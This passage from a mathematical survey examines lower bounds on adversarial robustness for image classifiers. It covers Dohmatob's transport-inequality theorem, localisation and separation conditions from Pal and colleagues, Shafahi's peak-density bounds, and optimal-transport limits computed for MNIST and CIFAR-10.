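Talagrand's inequality applies directly to an error set of any size. With 784 coordinates and 1% error, it gives no useful bound when the attacker can change at most 60 coordinates. Its lower bound on adversarial risk exceeds one half at 65 changes and reaches 99% at 85. For uniformly random bits, the exact result requires about 33 changes for one half and 65 for 99%, so the general bound requires roughly twice as many changes for one half. Using the inequality only to bound α and then applying the two-step theorem would raise the number of changes required for 99% from 85 to 129.

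The average number of changes has a shorter proof. Let D be the number of coordinates an attacker must change to reach E, and let a be its average. Changing one coordinate alters D by at most one. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, states that the probability of D falling at least t below its average is at most exp(−2t²/n). Now set t = a. The event D = 0 has probability err, because D is zero exactly when the input is already an error. Therefore

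err ≤ exp(−2a²/n), and so a ≤ √(n·ln(1/err)/2).

With 784 coordinates and 1% error, the attacker needs to change at most about 42 coordinates on average. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this bound for attacks that poison the training data, where each coordinate is one training example, but the proof holds for any independent coordinates.

### Transport distance and Marton's lemma

Dohmatob's theorem compares probability distributions in two ways. The transport distance W2(ν, μ) measures how far probability must be moved to turn the distribution ν into μ. It is the square root of the average squared distance moved, under the plan that makes this average smallest. The relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) is the average of ln(ν(x)/μ(x)) over points x drawn from ν, where ν(x) and μ(x) are the two densities. It is large when ν gives high probability to points that are rare under μ, and it does not depend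 on the distances between points.

A distribution μ satisfies the transport inequality T2 with noise level σ if

W2(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ))

for every distribution ν that has a density with respect to μ. In other words, a distribution that differs only moderately from μ in relative entropy must also be close to it in space. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ satisfies the inequality, and shifting it shows that no smaller σ would do. If ν is the same Gaussian moved by a distance m, the transport distance is m and the relative entropy is m²/(2σ²), so the two sides are equal.

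The link to error sets is a lemma that Dohmatob credits to the mathematician Katalin Marton. Take two sets A and B such that every point of A is at least ε from every point of B. Let μ_A be the distribution μ restricted to A, which is the distribution of an input known to lie in A, and define μ_B in the same way. The proof has three steps:

1. Any plan that turns μ_A into μ_B moves all of the probability by at least ε. Hence W2(μ_A, μ_B) ≥ ε.
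2. Transport distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through μ is at least as long as the direct route. Hence ε ≤ W2(μ_A, μ) + W2(μ, μ_B).
3. The density of μ_A is 1/P(A) times that of μ everywhere on A, so its relative entropy is ln(1/P(A)). The same holds for B. Applying T2 to each part of the detour gives

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/P(A))) + σ√(2 ln(1/P(B))).

Two sets that are far apart therefore cannot both have high probability. If each has probability 1%, they are at most 6.07σ apart. For comparison, two half-spaces on opposite sides of a Gaussian, each with probability 1%, are 4.65σ apart.

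To bound accuracy under attack, let A be the error set and let B be the inputs from which the attacker cannot reach it. B is the complement of the enlarged error set, so its probability is the accuracy under attack, acc_ε. Write ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/err)) for the first term on the right. When ε is greater than ε*, rearranging the inequality gives

acc_ε ≤ exp(−(ε − ε*)² / (2σ²)).

Up to ε*, the theorem gives no bound on accuracy under attack beyond the ordinary accuracy. Past ε*, the bound falls like the tail of a Gaussian, and at 2ε* it equals err. With 1% error, ε* is 3.03σ, and accuracy under attack is at most 63% at a budget of 4σ, 15% at 5σ and 1% at 6.07σ. The exact inequality for Gaussian data gives tighter limits of 5% at 4σ and 0.4% at 5σ.

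Marton's argument also works with T1, a weaker inequality than T2, because Step 1 still holds when the average distance replaces the root-mean-square distance. This is useful for strings of n independent coordinates under Hamming distance, which satisfy T1 with σ = √n/2, because T2 fails for random bits. With 784 coordinates and 1% error, ε* is then about 42 changes and the risk reaches one half at 59, slightly fewer than the 65 from Talagrand's inequality.

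### The theorem applied class by class

Dohmatob assumes that the inputs of each true class k, rather than the data as a whole, satisfy T2 with a noise level σ_k. He takes err to be the classifier's error rate on that class.

Pooling the classes would often break the assumption. Suppose two equally common classes are separated by a gap of width D, and consider a distribution that gives one class a slightly larger share, 1/2 + δ. Turning it into the original distribution requires moving a fraction δ of the probability across the gap, so the transport distance is at least D√δ. The right-hand side of T2 is only about 2σδ, which is smaller than D√δ once δ is small enough, so no single value of σ satisfies the inequality for every δ. For example, each of the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues satisfies T2, but their union does not.

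However, the theorem gives information only about classes on which the classifier makes mistakes. Overall accuracy under attack is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by how common each class is. Suppose there are ten equally common classes with the same σ, and the overall error is 1%. If the errors are spread evenly, the theorem limits accuracy under attack to 1% at a budget of 6.07σ. If all the errors fall in one class, that class has a 10% error rate and becomes vulnerable at a smaller budget, with an ε* of only 2.15σ. But the other nine classes have no errors, so the theorem's lower bound on overall adversarial risk can never exceed 10%.

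Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which the classifier errs if its output on the altered input differs from the original input's label. In the main theorem, the attacker must stay within the region where inputs of class k occur, and distance is measured along that region. If the classes do not overlap, everything in the region belongs to class k, so every successful attack produces a genuine error. The version for ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances lets the attacker leave the region, so the altered input may belong to another class.

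The theorem also bounds the average distance from an input of class k to the nearest error by ε* + σ_k√(π/2), which is 4.29σ_k for a 1% error. (The printed statement omits a factor of √2 from the first term, but the proof includes it.) T2 gives a smaller bound, without the second term. Any transport plan that moves the whole class into its error set must move each input at least as far as its nearest error, so the average distance is at most the transport distance from the class to its error set. T2 limits that transport distance to ε*, which is 3.03σ_k for the same 1% error.

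Dohmatob's bounds cover more distributions than those for the two spheres, but they are looser on the spheres themselves, even though he describes them as a strict generalisation. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, σ is about 0.045. With 1% error, Dohmatob's formula allows an average distance of up to 0.19, whereas the formula based on spherical caps gives 0.10. He compares the two by treating √(2 ln(1/err)) as roughly equal to Φ⁻¹(1 − err), an approximation he calls "very crude". At 1% error, the first is 3.03 and the second is 2.33.

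A further corollary extends the theorem to an attacker who may shift the distribution of each class, as long as inputs move by no more than ε on average. This attacker can move some inputs a long way and leave others alone. It can also move every input by at most ε, as the ordinary attacker does, so accuracy against it cannot be higher and the same bounds hold.

In a 2019 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Dohmatob presented the theorem as a "sharp and definitive limit" on the robustness anyone can guarantee, and added that research on defences remains compatible with it. The limit depends on the classifier, since ε* grows without bound as the error rate falls to zero. Accordingly, the slides from a talk later that year, *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Dohmatob, 2019), separate "classifier-dependent lower bounds" from "universal lower bounds" and list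 the theorem among the classifier-dependent ones.

### Experiments on simulated data and MNIST

Dohmatob tested the theorem on simulated data adapted from a 2018 paper by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, whose "no free lunch" theorem he generalises. Each input has a label Y of +1 or −1 and p independent features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηY and standard deviation 1. When η is small, a single feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of all p features can predict it reliably.

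The attacker can change every feature by up to a fixed amount, which is an ℓ∞ budget. Changing all p features by ε*/√p moves an input an ℓ2 distance of ε*, so the critical budget per feature is ε*/√p. With 1,000 features and 1% error, it is 0.096. Dohmatob trained a network with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units and measured its accuracy as the budget grew. Accuracy fell slowly up to the critical budget and then much faster, and it was below the ordinary error rate by twice the critical budget. (The text gives p = 1,000, but the figure's caption gives 10,000. The caption also gives η = 1, which would make the lowest achievable error rate smaller than 10⁻²⁰⁰, so η was probably measured on a different scale.)

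For this dataset, a simpler argument predicts much the same collapse in accuracy. Subtracting 2η from every feature turns the distribution of the positive class into that of the negative class. At a budget of 2η per feature, accuracy on positive inputs therefore cannot exceed the classifier's error rate on negative ones, and vice versa. For the best classifier, which has 1% error, 2η is 4.65/√p, while the concentration theorem needs a budget of 6.07/√p to reach the same conclusion. The simulation is consistent with the theorem, but it does not separate the effect of concentration from that of the two classes lying close together.

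For real data, Dohmatob trained a small convolutional network to 98% test accuracy on MNIST. As the size of the ℓ∞ attacks increased, its accuracy again fell slowly, then, past a transition point, dropped quickly to chance level. He takes this as a sign that the theorem may apply well beyond the distributions for which he can prove it, but notes that stronger support would need more extensive experiments.

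A curve of this shape is weak evidence that MNIST satisfies T2. The theorem gives an upper bound on accuracy that starts to fall only after ε*, so accuracy can drop earlier without contradicting it. A network whose accuracy collapses at a tenth of ε* is as consistent with the theorem as one whose accuracy collapses slightly beyond ε*.

The shape is also common among data that are not concentrated. Accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose nearest error is more than ε away, so it drops steeply wherever those distances are similar for many inputs. Suppose a class consists of 100 equally likely images, all far apart. A network mislabels one of them, and its decision boundary passes about 0.1 from each of the others. Accuracy stays at 99% up to a budget of about 0.1 and then falls to zero. Yet the class does not satisfy T2 for any σ, for the same reason that two separated classes do not.

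The budget at which accuracy drops could be a better test than the shape of the curve, but only with an independent value of σ, and Dohmatob reports none for MNIST. With 2% error and 784 pixels, the critical ℓ∞ budget is 0.10σ per pixel, so some value of σ will match any budget at which the drop occurs.

Gilmer and colleagues' comparison of two MNIST networks suggests that such a match would mean little. The adversarially trained network was about four times as robust as the ordinary one, although its error rate was twice as high (1.4% against 0.7%). Both networks have the same σ because the data are the same. If the errors are spread evenly over the digits, ε* is 3.15σ for the ordinary network and 2.92σ for the adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore sets a slightly lower limit for the more robust network. Since concentration would have limited both networks, the ordinary one must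 have failed at smaller perturbations largely because of how it was trained.

This comparison also counts against Dohmatob's conjecture, based on his results, that the concentration of the data "completely characterizes" accuracy under attack. Concentration limits how robust a classifier with a given error rate can be, but a network can fall far short of that limit. To test whether the limit applies to MNIST, we would need to use the images, rather than a network's failures, to estimate how quickly sets of digits grow.

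## The case that natural data escape the argument

Photographs occupy a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. An image with random pixel values looks like static, and almost never like a dog or a handwritten 3. By contrast, the data in the sphere and bit-string theorems are spread evenly over the whole space. Critics of the argument hold that natural classes occupy tiny, well-separated regions, so a classifier can leave a wide margin around each.

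### The peak density of a class

The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues guarantee adversarial examples even for a perfect classifier, but the guarantee weakens as a class becomes more tightly packed. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, let V_c be the peak density of class c divided by the density of the uniform distribution. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to class c. A random input from that class is then misclassified, or lies within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

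1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where ε is a distance along the surface. A class spread evenly over half of the sphere has V_c = 2. In 500 dimensions, at least 99% of its inputs are vulnerable at a budget of 0.14, while two random points are typically 1.57 apart.

Images fit more naturally in the unit cube, where each of n pixel values lies between 0 and 1. The uniform density there is 1, so the factor is simply the peak density U_c. With an ℓ2 budget, the probability is at least

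1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct it to π, which is what the proof supports.)

The proof applies Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector, which produces a uniform point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a set of volume v therefore has volume at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π)·ε) when enlarged by ε. The region not labelled c fills at least half of the cube, so its enlargement misses a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only inputs in that remaining volume are safe, and the probability that an input from the class falls there is at most U_c times that volume.

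If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U_c is 10 and at least 99% of each class is vulnerable to perturbations of size up to 1.25. For comparison, two random points in the cube are about 11.4 apart when images have 784 pixels.

Suppose there are two classes, one with every pixel value between 0 and 1/2 and the other with every value between 1/2 and 1. Each occupies 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, or about 10⁻²³⁶, so U_c is about 10²³⁶. The bound stays below zero until the budget reaches 13.1, which is more than the typical distance between two random points. The safe volume is still tiny, but the class is tiny too, and the proof doesn't rule out that the whole class lies inside the safe volume. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 1/2 makes no errors, and a typical image is at a distance of 7 from its decision boundary.

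If a class lies on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, it has no volume and U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the class some volume, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. The resulting bound may not be useful, however. Noise of up to 0.1 in either direction turns a single 784-pixel image into a cube of side 0.2, for which the bound is vacuous for perturbations of size up to 20. The greatest possible distance between two images is 28.

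### Image complexity and dimension

Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether high dimension itself makes images harder to defend. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by b² without adding any information. They proved that the best possible classifier's limit on robustness, measured in ℓ2 distance, is exactly b times as large for the enlarged images. A classifier for small images can handle large ones by averaging each block, and a classifier for large images can handle small ones by duplicating pixels. The ℓ2 length of each image also grows by a factor of b, so the limit is unchanged relative to that length.

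Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. With adversarial training, the perturbation size at which accuracy collapsed doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were near the fundamental limit, although a network well short of the limit could show the same scaling.

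Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so the digits occupy simpler regions with a higher peak density, while photographs vary in more ways.

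That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of peak density. CIFAR-10 is also a harder task, and its classes may be less well separated. The enlarged digits also have zero volume because their pixels are duplicates, so the cube theorem gives no bound for them.

### Two meanings of concentration

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned small volume into a general condition. They call a distribution q on n-dimensional space (C, ε, δ)-concentrated if some set S satisfies

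q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C·exp(−nε).

In other words, nearly all of the probability lies in an exponentially small volume. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024), a follow-up on attacks that change only a few pixels, renamed the property "localisation" to distinguish it from concentration of measure.

The two properties are usually cited for opposite conclusions. Concentration of measure makes every large set grow quickly, which helps an attacker. Localisation requires only that one small set hold most of the probability, which leaves room for a margin between classes. The survey by Xiong and colleagues similarly reports that high concentration of measure makes a dataset less robust, whereas tightly packed classes tend to go with higher accuracy under attack.

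A class can have both properties. Pal and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution on a cube of side a inside the unit cube. As a shrinks, the class becomes more localised, but its concentration under Hamming distance stays the same because rescaling the pixels doesn't change how many of them differ. In ℓ2, shrinking the cube brings the points closer together, so it takes a smaller budget to expand an error set. The table applies the cube inequality to 784 pixels, and its last column assumes errors on 1% of the class.

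| Side of the cube | Typical distance between two inputs | Budget below which Shafahi's bound is empty | Budget that puts half of the class within reach of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 20.0 | 0.19 |

Small volume therefore lets a class escape the theorem about perfect classifiers but not the argument from test error. A classifier that mislabels 1% of a concentrated class is vulnerable however small the class's volume is. The classifier can avoid this only if its error rate is extremely low or the class is not concentrated in measure, for instance because it consists of pieces separated by gaps.

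Pal and colleagues offer human vision as a counterexample. People sometimes confuse a 6 with a badly written 5, yet small ℓ2 perturbations rarely mislead them. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that the analysis by Mahloujifar and colleagues is loose. But the theorem in that analysis holds for any concentrated distribution, so human robustness would instead suggest that digits are not concentrated at the perturbation sizes people withstand. The volume of a class does not determine whether digits are concentrated at those sizes.

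### A necessary condition for robustness

Pal and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then at least one class is (C, ε, δ)-concentrated, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, every class is (C, ε, Kδ)-concentrated, where C is now the volume of the largest such region.

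Adversarial risk is an average over classes, so some class has a risk of at most δ. Let A be the region with that class's label, and let A⁻ be the part of A that lies more than ε from any other label. The robust inputs of the class all lie in A⁻, which therefore contains at least 1 − δ of its probability. To bound the volume of A⁻, the proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which states that when a set grows by ε in every direction, the nth root of its volume increases by at least the nth root of the volume of a ball of radius ε. Enlarging A⁻ by ε keeps it inside A, and all the data lie in a ball of radius 1, so

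Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε)·Vol(A).

With 784 dimensions and a budget of 0.1, A⁻ is at most about 10⁻³⁶ of the labelled region. A ball of radius 0.9 occupies the same fraction of a ball of radius 1, so a class can satisfy the condition and still extend almost all the way across the input space.

The theorem is also weakened by its assumption that every input is at least ε from the edge of the unit ball, which ensures that no perturbation can leave the space. This assumption alone confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is at most exp(−nε) times that of the whole ball. The exponential factor therefore appears whether or not a robust classifier exists. If one exists, the only change is that the constant C falls from the volume of the whole ball to that of one class's region.

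The few-pixel version does not need this assumption, but its conclusion is weak for realistic numbers of changed pixels. Pal and colleagues use Talagrand's inequality to show that if a classifier is robust to ε changed pixels, some class has most of its probability in a set of volume at most exp(−ε²/n)/(1 − v), where n is the number of pixels and v is the share of the cube with that class's label. For 13 changed pixels out of 784 and v = 0.1, the set can still fill up to 90% of the cube. They argue that ImageNet must be localised because people can ignore a few altered pixels, but they acknowledge that the degree of localisation is unknown.

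### Separated classes

Localisation alone does not make robustness possible, since two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k needs a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove that some classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ at budget ε.

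The classifier assigns label k to every point that is within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other class's set. If an input lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from the other sets, every point within ε of it therefore gets the label k. At most δ + γ of each class fails to meet these conditions. The proof relies on the separation between the sets and does not use their volume.

One of their examples has two classes on a sphere, one within 0.1 of the north pole and the other in the southern hemisphere. In each class, distance from its own pole is uniformly distributed, so the density is infinite at the poles and Shafahi's sphere bound is vacuous. The classes are at least 1.47 apart in any dimension, so a boundary halfway between them is at least 0.73 from every input.

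Pal and colleagues argue that natural images meet the separation condition too, because a small change to a photograph of a dog does not produce a photograph of a cat. This is a reasonable argument for very small perturbations, but they do not measure the separation of any natural distribution. They apply the theorem to the CIFAR-10 test images, treating each one as an equally likely input and all other images as impossible. A finite collection of distinct images always has gaps between its members, so the result provides little information about images outside the test set. *Concave Certificates* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its necessary and sufficient condition for robustness is for a finite dataset and a fixed classifier.

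None of this contradicts the impossibility theorems, as Pal and colleagues explain. Theorems based on concentration of measure give useful bounds when the data are spread out enough, which the separated classes are not. Other impossibility results concern the computational difficulty of finding a robust classifier, whereas Pal and colleagues' theorem proves only that one exists.

### Classifiers built from the geometry

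Pal and colleagues constructed a classifier for one kind of localised data, in which each class is assumed to lie near its own low-dimensional linear subspace. Researchers have used this model for images of faces under changing light. The classifier approximates an input as a weighted sum of training images, with a penalty that favours using few of them. This is equivalent to projecting a scaled copy of the input onto a polytope, a many-sided solid defined by the training images. The classifier then takes a majority vote among the few training images that define the face of the polytope where the projection lands. Every input that projects onto the same face gets the same label, so the certified region, where the label provably cannot change, is a polyhedron and can extend far in some directions.

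They trained the new classifier on 10,000 MNIST images scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1, and it correctly classified about 97% of a sample of 100 test images. They compared it with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and takes the most common label. Smoothing's guaranteed accuracy fell below chance at a perturbation budget of about 0.06. Its measured accuracy fell below chance at about 0.4 under attacks confined to the new classifier's certified regions, while the new classifier stayed accurate.

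That last result follows from the design of the test, since the new classifier's label cannot change inside its own certified regions. The experiment shows that those regions contain large perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier. It does not show that the new classifier resists every perturbation of that size, and a separate attack found ℓ2 perturbations that fooled it. On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues certified robustness to changes in features computed by a neural network rather than changes in pixels, and they left open whether small pixel changes can cause large feature changes.

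The 2024 classifier, Box-NN, has a guarantee that is easier to compare with those of other methods. Each of its boxes has a class label and specifies a range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image takes the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one. So if the nearest box with a different label is m pixels further away, changing fewer than m/2 pixels cannot alter the prediction.

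Pal and colleagues report the largest number of changed pixels at which guaranteed accuracy is still at least 50%. On MNIST, Box-NN reached 13, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), it reached 22, compared with 16 for the one earlier method they tested. Earlier methods had higher guaranteed accuracy than Box-NN against very small attacks. They also found that good boxes are harder to learn on more complicated datasets, and their results cover only these two.

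### Photographs at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on three collections of colour images, of vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they found the smallest box containing its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most. They computed λ = −ln(volume)/n, so that e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, which means the geometric mean side length fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

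With boxes this small, the cube theorem gives no bound unless the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. That threshold corresponds to a typical change of about 0.5 at the lower resolution and 0.96 at the higher one, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. Attacks succeeded with typical changes of 0.01 or less.

The volume estimates are rough. Each seed class had only 300 images, so the researchers generated 100 variants of each image by rotating, cropping and filtering it. The resulting 30,000 images barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions at the higher resolution, which probably makes the boxes too small. The box for the whole seed collection was also small, with a λ of 2.31, so much of the localisation is common to all the images and does not separate the classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test separation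 on real image distributions.

They also trained 192 networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 and attacked them all. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This threshold generally fell as resolution rose, so the networks became easier to fool while the images became more localised. For the most robust seed classifier at each resolution, the threshold was 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels, 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ at 256 and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 400.

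Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible. The averaging argument of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the networks are. One could shrink a 256-pixel image to 64 pixels by averaging blocks and pass it to the 64-pixel network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared size of a perturbation, so the combined classifier should have roughly the small network's threshold, which is nine times the best measured at 256 pixels. If the attacks found nearly the smallest successful perturbations at both resolutions, a more robust classifier was available at 256 pixels and training did not find it.

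### Whether training can find a robust classifier

The main reply to the case from natural data is that even if a robust classifier exists, it may not be learnable. Pal and colleagues accept this point. The sets on which natural classes lie may be very complicated, and a network can approximate them well enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems that provably have this gap. In these problems, a robust classifier exists, a reasonable number of examples is enough to identify it, and an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to compute, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find the robust one. Statistical-query algorithms learn only from estimated averages over the data, as gradient-based training largely does.

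In other problems the obstacle is the amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs cases in which the number of training examples must grow exponentially with the dimension. An input's robust features determine its label through a randomly chosen rule, so a learner can only guess the label for any combination of features missing from the training set. The paper also proves that exponentially many examples are enough whenever the inputs are bounded and a classifier robust to ℓ∞ perturbations exists. With that many examples, copying the label of the nearest one gives 99% accuracy under attack.

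*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites two earlier proofs that two-layer networks also have adversarial examples after training.

These results show that robust learning can be infeasible, but the hardest cases are artificial. A learner cannot generalise from examples of a random rule, whereas the appearance of a dog follows regularities that people learn from a limited number of examples. If human vision is as robust to small perturbations as Pal and colleagues believe, then robust learning on natural images does not require exponentially many examples, and current training methods are the obstacle.

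## The case for bounding robustness from class overlap instead of test error

A bound that starts from test error gives no information about a classifier that makes no errors, and it doesn't account for where the classes lie. But if an attacker can turn members of two classes into the same image, no classifier can label both correctly, whatever its test error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) therefore uses the class distributions to calculate the lowest adversarial risk any classifier could have.

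### Matching inputs of opposite classes

Suppose two classes are equally common, and an attack succeeds when the classifier's output differs from the original input's label (the corrupted-instance definition). If an input from one class is within 2ε of an input from the other, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so the attacker can move either input there. The classifier gives that point only one label, so the attack succeeds on at least one of the two inputs.

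Now match as many inputs as possible, each with a partner from the other class at most 2ε away, using no input twice. The classifier fails on at least half of the matched inputs. With continuous distributions, the matching pairs off probability instead of individual inputs. Let D_ε be the smallest share of each class that must stay unmatched. This is an optimal transport cost, where moving probability is free up to a distance of 2ε and costs 1 per unit beyond it. The formula is

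lowest adversarial risk = ½(1 − D_ε).

The matching argument shows only that the risk cannot be lower than this. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the two sides are equal, using a theorem of Strassen's:

D_ε = sup { p₁(A) − p₀(A^{2ε}) : A closed },

where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the two classes. Choose a set A that attains this value or comes close. Label everything within ε of A as class 1 and everything else as class 0. If a class 1 input lies in A, the attacker cannot move it out of the class 1 region. If a class 0 input lies outside A^{2ε}, the attacker cannot move it in. The classifier therefore withstands the attack on at least ½[p₁(A) + 1 − p₀(A^{2ε})] of all inputs. This is ½(1 + D_ε), or as close to it as we like, so the bound is exact.

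A small example has ten equally likely inputs on a line, with red ones at 0, 1, 2, 7 and 15 and blue ones at 3, 8, 9, 20 and 25. With a budget of 1, four red-blue pairs are close enough to conflict: 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 7 and 8, and 7 and 9. Since 3 and 7 each appear in two pairs, a matching can include only two pairs, such as 2 with 3 and 7 with 8. These two pairs contain 40% of the inputs, so the lowest adversarial risk is 20%. A classifier achieves this by misclassifying 3 and 7, labelling everything up to 3 red and everything from 7 to 10 blue.

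That classifier misclassifies 3 and 7 even without an attack. Another classifier can avoid all ordinary errors, because no two inputs coincide. But its adversarial risk is at least 40%, since the attacker can move 2 to 3, 3 to 2, 7 to 8 and 8 to 7. A bound based on test error would give no information about this risk, because the classifier's test error is zero.

Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite datasets, the formula is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, under which the largest number of pairs one can match equals the smallest number of inputs one must give up to remove every conflict. Their version of the formula also covers attacks that can't be defined by a distance, in which case two inputs conflict whenever the attacker can turn both into the same thing.

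The matching also gives an attacker a single attack that works against every classifier: move both members of each pair to their midpoint. This requires no knowledge of the classifier, whereas in the concentration argument the attacker has to know where the errors are.

With more than two classes, perturbations may move inputs from three different classes to the same point, where the classifier must get at least two of them wrong. Later work handles such cases with multimarginal transport, which matches several distributions at once. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) also extends the bounds to other loss functions.

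### Gaussian classes

For two Gaussian classes with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, Pydi and Jog show that the lowest risk under an ℓ2 attack is Φ((ε − m)/σ), where m is half the distance between the means. The best boundary is the flat one halfway between the means, as it is without an attacker. At ε = m the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

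In other cases the best classifier changes with the budget ε. If two Gaussian classes on a line have the same mean but different spreads, the best classifier assigns the outer regions to the wider class, and the thresholds depend on ε.

Bhagoji and colleagues find a similar effect when the attacker's metric does not match the shape of the data. Suppose the features are independent with standard deviation 1, and feature i has mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can shrink every mean by up to ε, which removes the difference between the classes in every feature with |μᵢ| ≤ ε.

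For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and 400 others have a mean of 0.1. The most accurate classifier uses all of them and has an ordinary risk of 0.2%, but its adversarial risk at a budget of 0.1 is 9%. The most robust classifier for that budget uses only the first feature, which lowers the adversarial risk to 2.9% but raises the ordinary risk to 2.3%.

They also calculate the lowest risk for a learner that must estimate the means from a limited number of examples. Their exact answer closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018.

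### Limits computed for image datasets

Computing the limit for a set of images requires only the distances between them. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, marked every pair within 2ε, and ran a standard matching algorithm. They then compared the results with adversarially trained networks.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the networks' error rates exceeded the lower bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging at budgets of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. But reducing the best possible classifier to guessing took a larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so overlap between the two classes does not explain why training failed there at 1.5.

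Under ℓ∞ attacks the limit was zero at almost every budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it became positive only at 0.5, where the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 it was positive only above 0.2, while the defences of the time worked against budgets up to 0.1. Pydi and Jog obtained similar results for classes 3 and 5. Their limit for CIFAR-10 was still zero at 40/255, or about 0.16.

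The limit can be zero for a sample but positive for the whole distribution, because samples in high dimension are far apart even when the classes overlap completely. Suppose two equally likely classes have the same Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation σ in each of 3,072 dimensions. No classifier can get below 50% error, even without an attacker. But if we draw 5,000 inputs from each class, hardly any two will be closer than 73σ, and the limit computed from the sample will be zero until the attacker's budget reaches about 36σ.

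A limit estimated from a finite sample is too low on average, because the best classifier for a sample can adapt to that sample. A positive estimate is therefore meaningful evidence that the classes overlap, while an estimate of zero is weak evidence that they are separated. Dohmatob (2020) notes in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate typically grows exponentially with the dimension.

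Pydi and Jog tried to avoid this by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. They matched the images, then applied the formula for two Gaussians to each matched pair. With σ set to half the mean distance between images of opposite classes, the lowest possible risk for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 was at least 25%, compared with zero for the original images.

The 25% bound applies to noisy test images, so it does not support their conclusion that no algorithm trained with Gaussian noise can have an adversarial error below 25% at this budget. The noise is also very large. For two images at the mean distance, the formula gives a 16% error even without an attacker, so much of the 25% probably comes from the noise.

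### Bounds from the spread of each class

In the 2020 paper, Dohmatob describes his new results as "in sharp contrast" with work that starts from nonzero test error, including his own earlier theorem.

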